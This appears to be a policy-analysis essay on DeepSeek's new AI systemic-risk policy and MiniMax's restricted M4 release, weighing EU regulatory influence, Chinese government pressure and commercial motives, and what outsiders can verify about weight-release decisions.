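The wording of DeepSeek's risk policy suggests some EU influence. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) reports that the policy treats "systemic risk" and "frontier risk" as synonyms, then uses "systemic risk" throughout. Chinese safety bodies more often use "frontier risk". "Systemic risk" is the term in the EU's AI Act, which puts extra duties on the developers of the most capable general models.

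The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for these developers. Its safety chapter describes how to manage systemic risks, and the European Commission (2025) says developers can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign the chapter commit to adopting a written safety framework. DeepSeek now has such a document, which could be useful if European regulators or customers ask for one.

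The lists of risks don't show which source mattered more. The European code specifies four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. DeepSeek also uses the term "harmful manipulation" but, like the Chinese framework, omits radiological and nuclear risks. DeepSeek's drafters may well have drawn on both documents. The influences are hard to separate anyway, because Chinese and European experts have been reading each other's work and signing the same statements for years.

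European law explains less about the tiers. A developer that cared only about compliance would have little reason to make the release of weights depend on how its model compares with rivals in each risk area. The Act also can't explain why MiniMax offers M4's restricted abilities only to institutions in China.

### Pressure from Beijing and from the market

Government pressure would explain that choice better. In July, Reuters reported that officials were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Such limits would have roughly the same effect as MiniMax's decision to keep the strongest abilities for trusted users in China. If MiniMax only wanted to help defenders, foreign software companies would be sensible partners too, since Chinese hospitals and banks also use their software. However, there is no public evidence that officials ordered MiniMax to do this,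 and the company may have thought domestic institutions were easier to check.

Companies had reason to expect official attention before the end of the year. In June, Tang Jie of Z.ai predicted on X that China would have a model on par with Anthropic's Mythos before 2027. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites his prediction and asks whether Beijing will respond as Washington did. Worry about Mythos's hacking abilities had led to what the newsletter calls a de facto system of approval before release in the US. A developer that expects something similar in China has good reason to write its own rules first, because officials might adopt them or at least decide that harsher ones are unnecessary. The state-led safety benchmark that Chen reported in July was another sign that regulators were paying attention to large models.

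The favourable coverage in the *Global Times* is consistent with this. Liu Wei of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications told the paper that the companies were raising the bar for frontier releases without abandoning open source. The same article accuses foreigners of hyping the dangers of Chinese open models, so the new policies also help China in its argument with American developers. Official approval after the event doesn't show that officials asked for the policies.

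American companies may also have set an example. 刘 discusses DeepSeek's announcement alongside two others. On 18 November OpenAI said it had paused the training of an internal model to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic had put off the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. Chinese developers follow these companies closely. They also risk falling less far behind by adopting a safety policy when a competitor says it has slowed down.

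Developers also have commercial reasons to delay or withhold weights. A company that keeps its best model behind an API can charge for every use, while published weights let other firms sell the same model more cheaply. MiniMax will be the only seller of M4 during the weeks before the weights come out. Claiming that a model is too powerful to release in full is good advertising as well.

Commercial interest and the safety rules both favour withholding a model in L3, so a decision to do so would reveal little about DeepSeek's motives. Money would be the likelier reason if DeepSeek withheld a model that led in business software but was weak in all four risk areas, and safety would be likelier if it withheld a cheap, middling model that was unusually good at biology. The policy's design is some evidence for the safety explanation, because a purely commercial rule would be based on a model's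 overall quality and wouldn't need separate risk areas. The two motives are hardest to distinguish for cyberattacks, where the most valuable coding model is often also the most dangerous.

### What outsiders can check

Some of DeepSeek's promises will be easy to check. The company says that in the model card, the document that accompanies and describes a model, it will state which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish each future release. Anyone can check whether that statement is there. Testers can also download the weights, compare the model with others in each risk area, and work out which tier DeepSeek should have chosen.

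The decision itself will be much harder to judge. DeepSeek promises to keep an internal record of its full analysis of the safety margin for top-tier models, but doesn't promise to publish it. Since the policy sets no numbers, a reader of a model card couldn't tell a wide margin from a narrow one that the committee called sufficient. Outsiders also can't see how the committee voted, whether an evaluator came under pressure, or how often members from the product team got their way. The document DeepSeek published is a summary of an internal policy.

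Liu doubts whether companies will keep voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interest. The L3 rule will be tested when DeepSeek has a model that matches the best American models at hacking and a Chinese rival is about to release a similar one. DeepSeek would lose users if it held its model back, and the rival's release might soon lower the tier of DeepSeek's model anyway.

Until MiniMax releases M4's weights, only the company knows how the restricted public version differs from the full version that selected institutions receive. After that, outsiders can test only the public version, so they can measure how much ability remains but not how much MiniMax removed. The remaining ability matters more to anyone worried about attacks.

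Ma also reports that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI have disclosed new restrictions to curb misuse, but doesn't describe them. Open releases have continued. On 4 December, the day after DeepSeek published its policy, TechNode reported that Alibaba had released the weights of a new Qwen4 model with 35 billion parameters. A model of that size is well below the frontier, so even a strict policy would allow its release.

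The absence of a release is hardest to interpret. If DeepSeek stops publishing the weights of its strongest models, its committee may have found a danger, the company may want more API revenue, or officials may have asked it to stop. If the committee rejects a model, outsiders will have no weights to test, and they won't know there was a decision unless DeepSeek announces it.
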